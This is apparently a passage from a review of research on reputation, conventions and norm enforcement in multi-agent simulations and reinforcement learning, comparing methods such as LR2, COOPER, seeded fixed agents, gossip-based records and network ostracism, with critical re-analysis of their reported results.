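| The agents themselves | None | No | Hardly any |
| The agents themselves | 50% | No | 30% |
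| The agents themselves | 50% | Yes | 80% |

The paper doesn't derive the 20 per cent threshold, but a simple calculation explains it. An agent that helps a good partner gives up *c* and secures a good label for the next encounter. If everyone except the fixed agents defects, the label is worth *b* only when the next partner is a fixed agent. Fixed agents make up a share *s* of the population, so helping is worthwhile when *sb* exceeds *c*, or when *s* exceeds *c*/*b*, which is one fifth here. This also explains why the same share was enough in populations of different sizes.

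As a control, Anastassacos and colleagues repeated the seeding with an assessment rule that labels everyone bad whatever they do. The fixed agents could not start cooperation under this rule, which suggests that seeding works only if the labels carry information. But fixed agents that help only good partners help almost nobody when everyone is labelled bad, so the control also deprives the learners of cooperative partners.

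The results with the introspective reward are better evidence that agreement on the labels matters. With this reward alone, almost 90 per cent of the learned strategies depended on the partner's label, but some learners helped only "good" partners and others only "bad" ones, and cooperation reached only 75 per cent. Adding 5 per cent of fixed agents raised cooperation to at least 90 per cent. Fixed agents make helping worthwhile by themselves only when they are 20 per cent of the population, so their main effect here was probably to get the learners to favour the same label.

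The fixed agents therefore provide a convention for the reputation system to use. They settle which label earns help, much as drivers who already keep left settle which side of the road a newcomer uses. Franks used planted agents to spread conventions where no reputation system exists. This experiment tests a convention and a reputation system together, so it bears on whether a shared convention makes reputation work better. The convention concerns action rules, because the authority fixes the assessment rule in all the runs that show the threshold.

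When the agents also had to learn how to award labels, a randomly chosen third party judged each encounter and received no reward for judging well. Even with half the population fixed and the introspective reward included, cooperation reached only 80 per cent. The learners settled on image scoring about three quarters of the time. Image scoring is vulnerable in evolutionary models, but it may have persisted here because half of the population could not change its behaviour.

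### Can learners manage without seeds?

*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) repeated the approach with a two-player public goods game, in which agents put coins into a pot that grows and is then split equally. In the version that amounts to a prisoner's dilemma, Q-learners with a form of stern judging cooperated without any fixed agents. The paper attributes the difference to a smaller gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

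A more important difference seems to be that their agents played 200 rounds in a row with the same partner, whereas the earlier agents changed partners every round. A label based on the partner's last act then works much like a memory of what that partner did to you, so direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation.

When the agents were unsure how much the pot would grow, cooperation in this game was 16 per cent without reputation and 33 per cent with it. Seeding the population with fixed agents raised it further, to 41 per cent when 30 per cent of agents were fixed, 64 per cent at 50, 76 per cent at 70 and 98 per cent at 90. The rise had no sharp threshold.

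Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, reached a more hopeful result with changing partners. They proved that, under image scoring, a population of Q-learners that help only good partners is stable if

*γq* > *c*/*b*,

where *γ* is the weight that a learner gives to the next payoff relative to the present one, and *q* is the chance that it sees its partner's reputation. The reasoning resembles that behind the seeding threshold, because in both cases a good name must bring enough help later to repay the cost now. In simulations with 100 agents, *b* = 5*c*, *q* = 0.9 and *γ* = 0.999, learners that began as defectors came to help good partners.

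However, Geng and colleagues had already set the learners to always refuse bad partners. The learners only had to decide whether to help good partners, so they could not settle on the opposite meaning of the labels. This restriction served part of the fixed agents' purpose. In further simulations, the designers supplied each of the leading eight assessment rules in turn, and learners that started from defection reached cooperation under all of them.

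### LR2: learning to judge one's neighbours

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets agents learn the assessment rule as well. Its method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), gives each agent two small neural networks. The first determines whether the agent cooperates, based on its own reputation and its neighbours' reputations. The second gives each neighbour a score between 0 and 1, based on what the neighbours did and the scores they have received. An agent's reputation is a running average of its neighbours' scores.

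Reputation affects behaviour through the reward. An agent that earns a payoff *r* in the game learns as if it had earned

[*β* + (1 − *β*)*P*] × *r*,

so a bad name shrinks its gains. The scoring network has a separate reward. It depends on how the agent fares with each neighbour compared with its neighbours on average, and it includes a penalty for disagreeing with other agents' scores. In training this network, LR2 takes into account how a score will change the neighbour's later behaviour.

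Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a square grid, where each played with its four nearest neighbours. The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When the payoff was 1.3 for exploiting a cooperator and −0.3 for being exploited, LR2 agents cooperated 98 per cent of the time. Agents without reputation never cooperated, and neither did agents that could see reputations but whose rewards did not depend on them. In a milder dilemma, with payoffs of 1.1 and −0.1, this last group cooperated 95 per cent of the time.

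The rescaled reward may therefore matter more than the learned judgments. By the end of training, cooperators had reputations of about 0.75 and defectors below 0.1. If *β* is 0.6 and a defector's reputation is close to 0, a gain of 1.3 from exploitation counts as about 0.78, while a cooperator's payoff of 1 counts as 0.9. An agent then does better to cooperate with a cooperator, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. It resembles the coordination game, except that cooperation is the better of the two outcomes.

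The choice of *β* strongly affects cooperation. In a slightly harsher version of the game, where the payoff for exploitation was 1.3, cooperation fell from 98 per cent at *β* = 0.5 to 82 per cent at 0.6 and 15 per cent at 0.7.

Ren and colleagues also trained learners under fixed assessment rules. The table compares these learners with LR2 in the harsher version, where an exploited cooperator gets −0.33.

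| Assessment rule | Exploitation pays 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned (LR2)** | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
| **Image scoring** | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| **Simple standing** | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| **Shunning** | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Stern judging** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that LR2 consistently beats the fixed rules, but simple standing does better in the two hardest cases. LR2 stays within five percentage points of image scoring in every case. This suggests that the agents learned something close to image scoring, which fits the high reputations of cooperators and the very low ones of defectors. Because the agents learned the rule, the designers didn't have to choose one, but learning it produced little more cooperation than the best simple rule.

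In one part of the study, Ren and colleagues kept the reputation system running and varied the diversity of assessments by changing the weight of the penalty for disagreement from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Cooperation was highest at 0.2 in every case, and in the hardest dilemma it was lowest at 1, so some pressure to agree helped. Strong pressure may have done harm because agents can avoid the penalty by giving everyone similar scores, and they can't use such scores to identify who cooperates.

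### COOPER: learning from the game alone

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removes the special reward for reputation. Its method, COOPER, trains three connected parts of each agent. One combines the agent's opinions with those of its neighbours in a social network, another revises its opinion of a partner after they play, and the third chooses actions. When a choice earns a good payoff, training adjusts all three parts, so agents, unlike those in Xu and colleagues' model, have an incentive to form opinions that help them decide whom to help.

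Most experiments used ten agents in a donation game where helping lowered the donor's payoff by 0.3 and raised the recipient's by 0.5. Song and colleagues tried three kinds of network: fully connected, scale-free, and small-world, which has mostly local links and a few long-range shortcuts. When all the agents used the same method, COOPER outperformed LR2 on every network, as well as PPO, a widely used learning method without a reputation module. It also did modestly better in the coin game, where agents on a grid can take coins that belong to their partner.

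Cooperation was highest on scale-free networks and lowest on fully connected ones. The table gives the figures for scale-free networks, where every pair of agents met about five times per episode.

| Condition | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, all opinions start at 0 | 73% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
| 60 agents | 34% |
| 10 agents, all opinions start at the minimum, −1 | 56% |
| 10 agents, opinions start at random | 48% |
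| 10 agents, all opinions start at the maximum, +1 | 38% |
| 10 agents that can misreport their opinions | 47% |

Song and colleagues suspect that cooperation fell in larger populations because gossip took longer to reach everyone. Populations of all three sizes were trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may also need more training.

In the fully connected network, all ten agents converged on the same odd rule. After helping a partner, an agent lowers its opinion of that partner by about 1, and after refusing, it raises its opinion by about 1. It helps partners it rates above −0.3 and refuses those it rates below −0.6. Two agents whose opinions of each other start at 0 therefore alternate between both helping and both refusing. They average 0.1 per encounter, instead of the 0.2 they would get from constant cooperation.

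Song and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium and show that an agent gains nothing by defecting once. But in the rule as written, an agent's opinion depends on its own last action, not its partner's. An agent that always defects would therefore still receive help in every second encounter and average a payoff of 0.25, two and a half times what it would earn by following the rule. The population has agreed on a rule that has agents take turns but does not identify defectors, so uniform assessment rules do not make reputation informative in this case.

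In the scale-free network, agents in different positions learned different rules. The hub, which has many connections, alternated much like the agents in the fully connected network. Leaf agents, which have few connections, helped only some of the time if the last encounter had been mutually cooperative, and always helped otherwise. More diverse assessment rules went together with more cooperation, but the networks also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity.

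### Do these methods answer the problem of free choice?

Both methods produce more help than the two or three acts per hundred encounters that Xu and colleagues found under free choice in populations of about 50. COOPER reached 34 per cent with 60 agents, even though help was worth less than twice what the helper gave up, compared with five times in Xu and colleagues' model. But COOPER's agents meet the same partners repeatedly and remember their last two encounters with each. When Song and colleagues removed the part that learns from these encounters, cooperation never emerged, whereas removing gossip only reduced it. Some of COOPER's success therefore comes from trust based on direct experience rather than from reputation.

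LR2's population of 400 is also less demanding than it sounds, because each agent deals with only four others. In the easiest case in the table above, cooperation fell to 1 per cent when agents had eight neighbours. In a population without fixed neighbours, cooperation stayed near 99 per cent when agents met one or four partners per round, but dropped to zero when they met eight.

The designers also control how every agent learns, which is a serious limitation for open systems. LR2 changes what its agents count as a reward, and independently built agents need not use the changed reward. Ren and colleagues tested this by adding agents that responded only to the game's payoffs. They call these agents adversarial, but ordinary self-interested newcomers would behave the same way. When these agents made up 10 per cent of the population, cooperation fell from 82 to 35 per cent in the easiest case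 and to zero in the two hardest. At 30 per cent, cooperation ended in every case.

Song and colleagues also placed one COOPER agent as a newcomer among nine agents with fixed rules. It quickly learned to cooperate with agents that repaid cooperation. In another test, the nine helped only agents with scores above 0.5. All scores started at 0, so the nine would never have helped one another without the newcomer. The COOPER agent helped them until its own score was high enough, and its good opinion of them then spread by gossip and led them to help each other. It outperformed learners based on LR2, on Anastassacos and colleagues' introspective reward, and on the fixed stern judging used in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024).

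These tests are easier than learning a reputation system from nothing, because the nine agents already agree that cooperation raises a score and defection lowers it. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, a single learner also joined agents with fixed strategies, but it had to learn what high and low scores meant from how the others responded. When each pair of agents met only once, so that direct reciprocity could not help, the learner's payoff fell from 99 to 79 per cent of the full-cooperation level and it began to rate everyone the same. LR2 agents settled on almost never helping in the main version of this test.

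Agents may also join, leave or change contacts. Wu and Silva point out that COOPER assumes a static network and that LR2's agents interact within fixed neighbourhoods. Song and colleagues did not test whether a population of COOPER agents could withstand newcomers that defect or use another learning method. The alternating rule suggests that a fully connected population could not withstand them unless its agents learned a different rule in response.

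## Reputation that protects agents who follow a norm

Most of the experiments so far tested whether shared rules or conventions help reputation, but reputation can also help agents that follow a norm. These agents pass up gains that violators take, and they may lose less if reputation lets them recognise the violators. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998), in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, tested this with simulated agents that compete for food.

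### Food, attacks and a norm of possession

In *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, Hales (2002) rebuilt the model, in which 50 agents search for food on a ten-by-ten grid. Each agent starts with 40 units of energy, uses one unit per move, and dies if it runs out. The grid always holds 25 food items worth 20 units each.

An agent must pick up its food and prepare it before eating, and a neighbour can attack during this time. An attack takes 4 units from both agents, and the attacker gets the food if it is stronger. When food appears, it belongs to the nearest agent. The norm forbids attacks on agents that are eating their own food.

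The agents differ in what they do when they find no free food:

- **Blind agents** attack any neighbour that has food.
- **Strategic agents** attack only if the neighbour is no stronger than they are. Among norm-followers, they count as cheaters.
- **Norm-followers** attack only if the neighbour is no stronger and does not own the food.

The main outcome is strength, the energy an agent has at the end of a run. *Reputation for Complex Societies* (Giardini, Conte and Paolucci, 2017) describes it as an average per agent. The other measures are inequality (the standard deviation of strength) and the number of attacks. The table gives the original results for populations with a single strategy.

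| Everyone is | Strength | Inequality | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blind** | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |
| **Strategic** | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
| **A norm-follower** | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |

Agents therefore do best when everyone follows the norm. But when followers share the grid with cheaters, the cheaters attack followers' property while their own is safe.

### What reputation changes

Castelfranchi and colleagues compared three conditions, each with equal numbers of cheaters and followers. In one, followers keep no records. In another, a follower marks any agent that attacks it while it is eating its own food. From then on, the follower ignores the marked agent's property rights and treats it as a strategic agent would. These marks are a form of trust. In the third condition, followers also copy marks from neighbours they have not marked themselves, which makes the marks a reputation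 spread by gossip.

The table shows average strength in the original study and in Hales's version.

| What followers know | Cheaters, original | Followers, original | Cheaters, Hales | Followers, Hales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 5,897 | 2,634 | 5,384 | 2,800 |
| **Their own experience** | 5,973 | 3,764 | 5,329 | 2,870 |
| **Exchanged records** | 4,968 | 4,734 | 4,317 | 3,880 |

In the original study, followers ended with 45 per cent of the cheaters' strength when they kept no records, 63 per cent when they used their own experience and 95 per cent when they exchanged records. In Hales's version, the figures were 52, 54 and 90 per cent, so personal experience hardly helped. Hales suspects this is because agents in the new version act one at a time in random order, whereas the original agents acted simultaneously.

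Exchanging records reduces the number of attacks followers must suffer before they can identify every cheater. With 25 followers and 25 cheaters, followers that rely on their own experience must suffer 625 attacks, one for each pair of follower and cheater, before their records are complete. If they exchange records, 25 attacks are enough, one per cheater, although the information takes time to spread. Castelfranchi and colleagues found that followers did better on crowded grids, but even there they never matched the cheaters without exchanging records.

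Exchanging records moves strength from cheaters to followers without adding to the total. In Hales's version, the population's average strength was about 4,100 in all three conditions. Exchange lowered the cheaters' average by about 1,010 and raised the followers' by the same amount. In the original study, the population's average rose from about 4,270 to 4,870 when followers used their own experience, and hardly changed when they also exchanged records. It remained well below the 5,585 that agents reach when everyone follows the norm.

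The experiment compares a norm alone with a norm and reputation together, and followers do clearly better with both. It has no condition with reputation alone, because a mark records a breach of the norm and would mean nothing without that norm. Agents keep their strategies for life, so the results do not show whether the norm would spread. Cheaters still finished slightly ahead, which suggests that agents that copied the strongest would gradually abandon the norm. Giardini and colleagues limit the claim that exchange equalizes outcomes to populations with equal numbers of cheaters and followers.

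### Judging a whole group by one member

Hales then gave every agent a visible colour and had followers keep one record per colour instead of one per agent. A single attack on an owner permanently gives every agent of the attacker's colour a bad reputation. The table gives results for followers that exchange records, starting with ordinary individual reputations.

| Who shares a reputation | Cheaters' strength | Followers' strength | Inequality among followers |
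|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 4,317 | 3,880 | 711 |
| **Ten random groups** | 4,286 | 3,820 | 1,746 |
| **Ten groups, each with one strategy** | 3,906 | 4,370 | 734 |
| **Two groups, each with one strategy** | 3,730 | 4,559 | 713 |
| **Two groups, after swapping one pair** | 4,146 | 3,993 | 1,791 |

Norm followers overtook the cheaters when all the members of a group used the same strategy. With two such groups, the first attack by any cheater could warn followers about all 25 cheaters. Swapping just one follower for one cheater between the groups removed this advantage. The misplaced cheater gave the 24 followers in its group a bad reputation, and soon all the agents ignored one another's property rights. Inequality among followers rose almost to 1,932, the level among cheaters.

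Bad reputations spread partly through retaliation. When a norm follower attacks an innocent member of a group marked as bad, the victim marks the attacker's group in return. Image scoring causes similar damage because it lowers an agent's score even when the agent's refusal to help is justified.

Hales's extension bears on whether reputation works better when agents are less diverse. It varies the diversity of action rules within each group that shares a reputation, but the population always contains 25 cheaters and 25 followers. Reputation protected followers best when the agents in a group behaved alike, as one would expect from Franks's hypothesis. But the population as a whole was equally diverse in every case, so the benefit came from matching groups correctly to behaviour, and the designer assigned those groups. Permanent marks probably exaggerate the harm from one misfit, and a group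 score averaged over many acts might still work despite one.

### Blocking violators in a network

Followers can stop a cheater from approaching them in a network where agents reach one another through intermediaries, which they cannot do on the grid. Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, in *Friends No More*, proposed a way to do this for systems such as Gnutella, a file-sharing network whose users could download without sharing anything. Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma, and the norm is to cooperate.

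1. An agent that wants a partner asks a neighbour for a list of its neighbours. It picks one and either plays with it or asks it for a further list. The agents along the resulting path are mediators.
2. The two partners play. Violators always defect.
3. If the victim is an enforcer, it blocks the violator and reports it to the mediators. Any enforcers among them block it too.
4. An enforcer refuses to play with agents it has blocked and gives them no lists. In a stricter version, it also leaves them off the lists it gives to others.

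Once all of a violator's neighbours have blocked it, it cannot reach anyone and is ostracised without an order from a central authority. The other law-abiding agents, called "meek", cooperate but never block or report anyone.

In simulations with 100 agents, violations fell as the share of enforcers rose. Some populations had no enforcers, so the norm alone can be compared with the norm plus enforcement. The stricter version protected meek agents better in random and small-world networks but made little difference in trees, where each agent has one parent and some children.

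*A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (Perreau de Pinninck et al., 2009) later proved limits on the number of violations. If all agents refuse further dealings with any agent that has wronged them, each pair can have at most one violation. The maximum for *N* agents is therefore *N*(*N* − 1)/2, or 4,950 when *N* is 100.

If all agents also report violators, refuse them introductions and leave them off their lists, a violator can offend only once through each neighbour, because that neighbour learns of the offence and never helps it again. The maximum number of violations becomes twice the number of links, which is 1,000 in a network with 500 links. If only ten agents are violators and each has ten neighbours, the limit falls from 990 violations to 100. Adding just one of the three extra measures does not lower the limit, because a clever violator can choose its victims in an order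 that makes that measure ineffective.

These proofs assume that everyone enforces the norm. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues therefore ran 552,960 simulations in which 10 to 50 per cent of agents were enforcers and some violators avoided the enforcers they knew of. The table shows how much each change reduced the number of violations per violator per round, in percentage points.

| Change | Average reduction |
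|---|---|
| **Enforcers rise from 10 to 50 per cent** | 17.8 |
| **Enforcers leave violators off their lists** | 7.4 |
| **Enforcers refuse violators introductions** | 3.1 |
| **Enforcers report violators to mediators** | 0.3 |

Reporting had little effect because violators can also be mediators, and they learn from the reports which agents are enforcers to avoid. Reporting lowered the violation rate by 1.15 points in runs with fewer rounds than agents, since enforcers could identify violators they had not yet met, but raised it by 0.4 points in runs with more rounds than agents. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest reporting only to trusted mediators or only while a network is new.

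The 0.3-point gain is the fairest measure of what shared reports add here, because enforcers in every run already refused to deal with agents that had wronged them. It is much smaller than the gain on Castelfranchi and colleagues' grid, where cheaters did not use the followers' records to choose easier victims.

Trees also went from having the fewest violations of any network shape in the first simulations to having the most in the later ones. In the later simulations, they had about 13 points more than random networks, while small-world and scale-free networks were within a point of random ones. Agents near the top of a tree receive many reports because they mediate many encounters. This helped the early enforcers, but once violators could use reports too, it helped violators in the same positions.

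The trees also had far fewer links: a tree of 100 agents has 99, while the random networks of that size averaged about 495. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of shape from that of density. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues still recommend a tree if the designer controls every agent that has others below it, and advise against one otherwise. This advice is consistent with the limit on violations, since a tree of 100 agents that all enforce the norm allows at most 198 violations.

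### Separate reputations for rules and conventions

Unexpected behaviour does not always deserve exclusion. *A Peer-to-Peer Normative System to Achieve Social Order* (Grizard, Vercouter and colleagues, 2007) presents a file-sharing network that distinguishes global rules from local conventions, a distinction adapted from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela. An authority issues the rules, which apply to everyone and carry stated penalties. A convention is what a particular group approves of and expects, and each agent decides how to react when others depart from it.

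One rule in a file-sharing network is that agents must pass on their neighbours' search requests. A convention might set how many steps a request travels. Agents looking for rare files want their requests to travel far, while those looking for common files prefer shorter searches that put less load on the network.

Each agent has a controller, a separate program that observes its messages. When an agent breaks a rule, its controller asks the controllers of the agents concerned to lower the violator's reputation. An agent can query its own controller about its neighbours and drop those with poor reputations. The rule requires agents to forward requests only from trusted neighbours, so an agent can ignore a known violator without harming its own reputation. Refusing a bad partner doesn't harm an agent's reputation under simple standing either.

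Departures from a convention affect a second reputation, which the agent keeps for itself. Controllers also tell one another which conventions their agents follow. An agent could therefore distinguish a neighbour that prefers longer searches from one that is unreliable, and look for neighbours whose conventions match its own. Conventions would then become less diverse within neighbourhoods, even if they did not across the whole network.

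The experiment tested only the rule about passing on requests. Fifty agents, each with two to five neighbours, searched for files over 15 cycles. Reputations started at 0.8, rose by 0.01 when an agent obeyed the rule and fell by 0.02 when it did not. Agents dropped any neighbour whose reputation fell below 0.5. After five cycles, one agent began ignoring half of the requests it received. Its neighbours started to drop it around cycle 9. By cycle 11 it received no files, and by cycle 12 no agent passed on its requests.

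Reputation therefore excluded a frequent violator quickly. It would not have excluded an agent that obeys more than two thirds of the time, because with these settings such an agent gains reputation on average. For example, an agent that ignores a quarter of its requests gains an average of 0.75 × 0.01 − 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.0025 per request.

Grizard and colleagues also report that agents with good reputations ended up at the centre of communities of similar agents, but the results they present follow only the single violator and do not measure communities. They tested reputation with a rule, but did not run a comparison with reputation switched off. They had designed the part of the system that handles conventions but had not finished building it, so they did not test the combination with conventions.

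### Matching the punishment to the record

Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues criticise permanent ostracism in *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability* because it gives violators no chance to reform. Their agents base penalties on the offender's record. The model builds on Axelrod's simulation, so its agents vary in boldness and vengefulness. They adjust both traits by learning from the payoffs of their own actions. The model also includes Axelrod's "metapunishment", a penalty for agents that fail to punish a violator.

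The simulation has 1,000 agents in a scale-free network, and one agent requests a service from another through a chain of mediators. If the provider defects, only the agent that made the request can punish it. The mediators can punish that agent if it lets the matter go. The strength of a punishment is

share of remembered dealings in which the provider defected × number of those defections × 1 unit.

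A provider that defected in one of ten remembered dealings receives a penalty of 0.1, while one that defected in all ten receives a penalty of 10.

Defecting gains the provider 3 units. With so many agents, any two rarely meet often enough for the victim to build up a record. If the victim remembers just one encounter, in which the provider defected, the penalty is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and defection remains profitable. In all 1,000 runs with this method, agents ended up both bold and vengeful, so they kept breaking the norm and punishing one another.

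In the reputation condition, the victim asks the mediators to assess the provider and adds their average to its own assessment. If the mediators' average is 4, the penalty rises from 1 to 5 and exceeds the gain from defection. Boldness fell sharply in this condition, while vengefulness stayed high. Penalties exceeded the gains from defection, whereas without reputation they had been well below them.

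The study clearly compares punishment based only on an agent's own experience with punishment that also uses reputation, and only punishment that used reputation established the norm. But adding the mediators' assessments also makes punishments larger, and the study does not control for their size. If the basic unit of punishment were 4 instead of 1, even a victim that remembered a single defection would impose more than the 3 units gained by defecting. This might deter violators without reputation, although it would also punish occasional offenders more harshly.

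Mahmoud and colleagues also did not test reputation without punishment, for example by letting agents avoid providers with bad records. Giardini and colleagues compare reputation, punishment and the two together in public goods games, and conclude that the combination is a powerful way to detect and deter cheaters.

### Who bears the burden of enforcement

Reputation protects followers only if some agents supply the information and act on it. On Castelfranchi and colleagues' grid, acting on it can benefit a follower, which loses 4 units of energy by attacking a known cheater but may win food worth 20. Followers punish a cheater by withdrawing the norm's protection, so they gain opportunities instead of giving them up.

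Exchanging records uses no energy in the model. Giardini and colleagues describe the exchange as a kind of reciprocal altruism, in which followers give one another knowledge that protects them all. A follower that accepted information without sharing any would be equally protected, but the model does not include such agents. Withholding information is a serious problem for reputation in general, and Santos and colleagues warn that cooperation may collapse if agents do not report their interactions.

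In a network, enforcers must store records and give up some possible partners. If an enforcer is the only connection between two parts of the network, hiding a violator from its lists may also cut off innocent agents on either side from each other. Extra links reduce this risk but give violators more routes to their victims.

Reporting may still benefit the enforcer, because violators that learn its identity avoid it and look for meek agents, which do not enforce the norm. Part of the harm would then shift to those agents. The overall violation rate counts offences against everyone, so it doesn't show how much the enforcers gained.

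Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues leave the question of incentives to future work, but they suggest that designers offer a free program with all the enforcement measures built in. Enforcement would then be the default, and anyone who wanted to avoid it would have to write another program. Grizard and colleagues instead assign monitoring to the controllers, which an internet provider might run. Ordinary agents then don't have to report anything, but the system depends on a trusted third party to supply honest controllers, which is in tension with the aim of doing without a central authority.

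Mahmoud and colleagues keep agents punishing violators through metapunishment, which penalizes agents that fail to punish. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues point out that a norm requiring enforcement must itself be enforced, and so must any norm added to enforce it. Mahmoud and colleagues' model avoids this regress by using one trait, vengefulness, for both kinds of punishment, so an agent that learns to punish violators to escape metapunishment also becomes more likely to metapunish. In an open system, an independently built agent could punish violators without metapunishing.

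## Copying the strategies of reputable neighbours

The agents on Castelfranchi and colleagues' grid never changed strategy, so reputation could protect agents who followed a norm but couldn't lead others to adopt it. When agents can change strategy, reputation may also affect whose strategy they copy. Franks proposed this idea, reputation-weighted adoption, but did not test it. *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which agents choose between contributing to a public good and free riding. Its model contains no conventions, so it covers only the adoption of cooperation or defection.

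### Choosing a model by reputation

The model places 2,500 agents on a square grid. Each agent runs a public goods game with its four neighbours and joins the games that they run, so it plays in five groups of five. In each group, a cooperator puts 1 unit into a pot and a defector puts in nothing. The model multiplies the pot by *r* and divides it equally among the five members. A cooperator gets back *r*/5 from its own unit, so contributing lowers its payoff when *r* is below 5, although the group gains when *r* is above 1.

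Reputations run from 0 to 100. After each round, an agent's reputation becomes

*α* × its old reputation + (1 − *α*) × its neighbours' average ± *δ*,

with *δ* added for cooperating and subtracted for defecting. He and colleagues call the neighbours' influence "assimilation". In most runs *α* is 0.5 and *δ* is 5, so a cooperator with a reputation of 60 whose neighbours average 40 falls to 55 despite having cooperated.

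The agent then picks one neighbour as a possible model. Its chance of picking neighbour *j* is

*P*ⱼ = exp(*λR*ⱼ/100) / Σₖ exp(*λR*ₖ/100),

where *R* is a neighbour's reputation, the sum runs over all the neighbours, and *λ* is the strength of the bias. (The published formula also includes the learner's own reputation, but it cancels out.) When *λ* is 0, each neighbour has a 25 per cent chance. When *λ* is 2, neighbours with reputations of 100, 50, 50 and 0 have chances of about 53, 20, 20 and 7 per cent.

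Finally, the agent compares its payoff with that of the neighbour it picked based on reputation. The more the neighbour earned, the more likely the agent is to adopt its strategy.

Reputation also affects payoffs. The factor *r* in each group is a basic multiplier plus *β* times the central agent's reputation divided by 100, so groups around more reputable agents earn more from the same contributions.

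### How much the bias contributes

He and colleagues varied these parameters separately, so the copying bias can be distinguished from the payoff bonus. The table gives their results for a strong dilemma, with a basic multiplier of 2.

| Copying bias *λ* | Payoff bonus *β* | Reputation change *δ* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 5 | Everyone defects |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | Everyone defects |
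| 2 | 2 | 0 | Everyone defects |
| Small | 2 | Small | Cooperation stays low for a long time |
| Large | 2 | Small | Cooperation soon becomes high |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | Cooperation recovers from an early fall and stays high |

The fourth and fifth rows differ only in the bias, so they show that copying reputable neighbours can help cooperation spread. The second row shows that the bias is not enough by itself. Without the bonus, a cooperator gets back only 0.4 of each unit it contributes. Its good reputation makes neighbours more likely to consider it as a model, but many find that it earns less than they do and keep defecting.

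A bonus of 2 raises the multiplier to at most 4, so even in the most reputable groups a contributor gets back only 0.8 of its unit, and agents still face a dilemma, though a milder one. With a bonus above 3, a contributor to the most reputable groups gets back more than its unit, so high cooperation in that range is weak evidence about imitation. The same is true when the basic multiplier exceeds 5, where He and colleagues found high cooperation with every combination they tried.

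Assimilation also weakens the copying bias. The reputation of a lone defector surrounded by cooperators with reputations of 100 settles at 100 − *δ*/(1 − *α*), or 90 with the usual settings, because its neighbours' high reputations offset most of what it loses by defecting. With *λ* at 2, a cooperator next to it picks it as a possible model 21 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if it chose at random. If *α* were 0.9, the defector's reputation would settle at 50 and it would be picked 11 per cent of the time. This fits He and colleagues' finding that cooperation is easier to sustain when reputations depend more on an agent's own past and when each act changes them more.

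### Models that use reputation differently

Several recent models also combine reputation with imitation or learning, but their agents do not seek out reputable neighbours to copy. In Feng, Han and colleagues (2024), each agent picks a neighbour at random and compares their "fitness", which is reputation multiplied by payoff. The higher the neighbour's fitness, the more likely the agent is to copy its strategy. With probability *m*, usually 20 per cent, the agent ignores its neighbours and changes strategy at random.

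In a prisoner's dilemma among 10,000 agents, cooperators died out under strong temptation when agents only imitated, but survived at every level of temptation when agents also made random changes. Random changes alone would produce some cooperation. If a fifth of agents chose at random and everyone else defected, about 10 per cent would still cooperate. Feng and colleagues report that cooperation always exceeded the level expected from this effect. In the snowdrift game, where an agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner, random changes lowered cooperation, which reached 100 per cent without them when temptation was weak but never exceeded 80 per cent with them.

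Faster changes in reputation helped cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only when temptation was weak. One likely reason is that multiplying a negative payoff by a good reputation makes it more negative. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones earns 1 − 3*t*, where *t* is the temptation. When *t* is 0.1, this payoff is 0.7, so a better reputation makes the agent more attractive to copy, but it has the opposite effect when *t* is 0.7 because the payoff is then −1.1.

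Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, use reinforcement learning, and their agents copy nobody. Each of 10,000 Q-learners plays a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours and learns from the reward

(1 − *ρ*) × its own payoff + *ρ* × its neighbours' average payoff,

where *ρ* is the neighbours' average reputation on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's introduction describes this weight as depending on the learner's own reputation, but the equations use the neighbours'. An agent surrounded by defectors therefore learns mostly from its own payoff, while an agent surrounded by cooperators learns to value what they earn.

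Zhao and colleagues derive how reputable the neighbours must be. If *b* is the extra payoff from defecting, an agent that cooperates gives up *b* and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + *b*)/4. Cooperation then brings the higher reward when *ρ*(1 + *b*)/4 exceeds (1 − *ρ*)*b*, or

*ρ* > 4*b*/(1 + 5*b*).

If cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, two cooperating neighbours out of four are enough when *b* is below one third, but an agent needs three when *b* is higher. Large clusters of cooperators can therefore survive where small ones fail. In the simulations, populations could reach full cooperation when *b* was 0.42 or less. At 0.47, some runs ended with about 80 per cent cooperation and others with none, depending on the random starting conditions. Above 0.47, everyone defected.

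The weight in Zhao and colleagues' model changes which outcomes the agents learn to pursue, much as LR2's rescaled reward does, although their paper describes reputation as information rather than an incentive. A self-interested newcomer could ignore its neighbours' payoffs.

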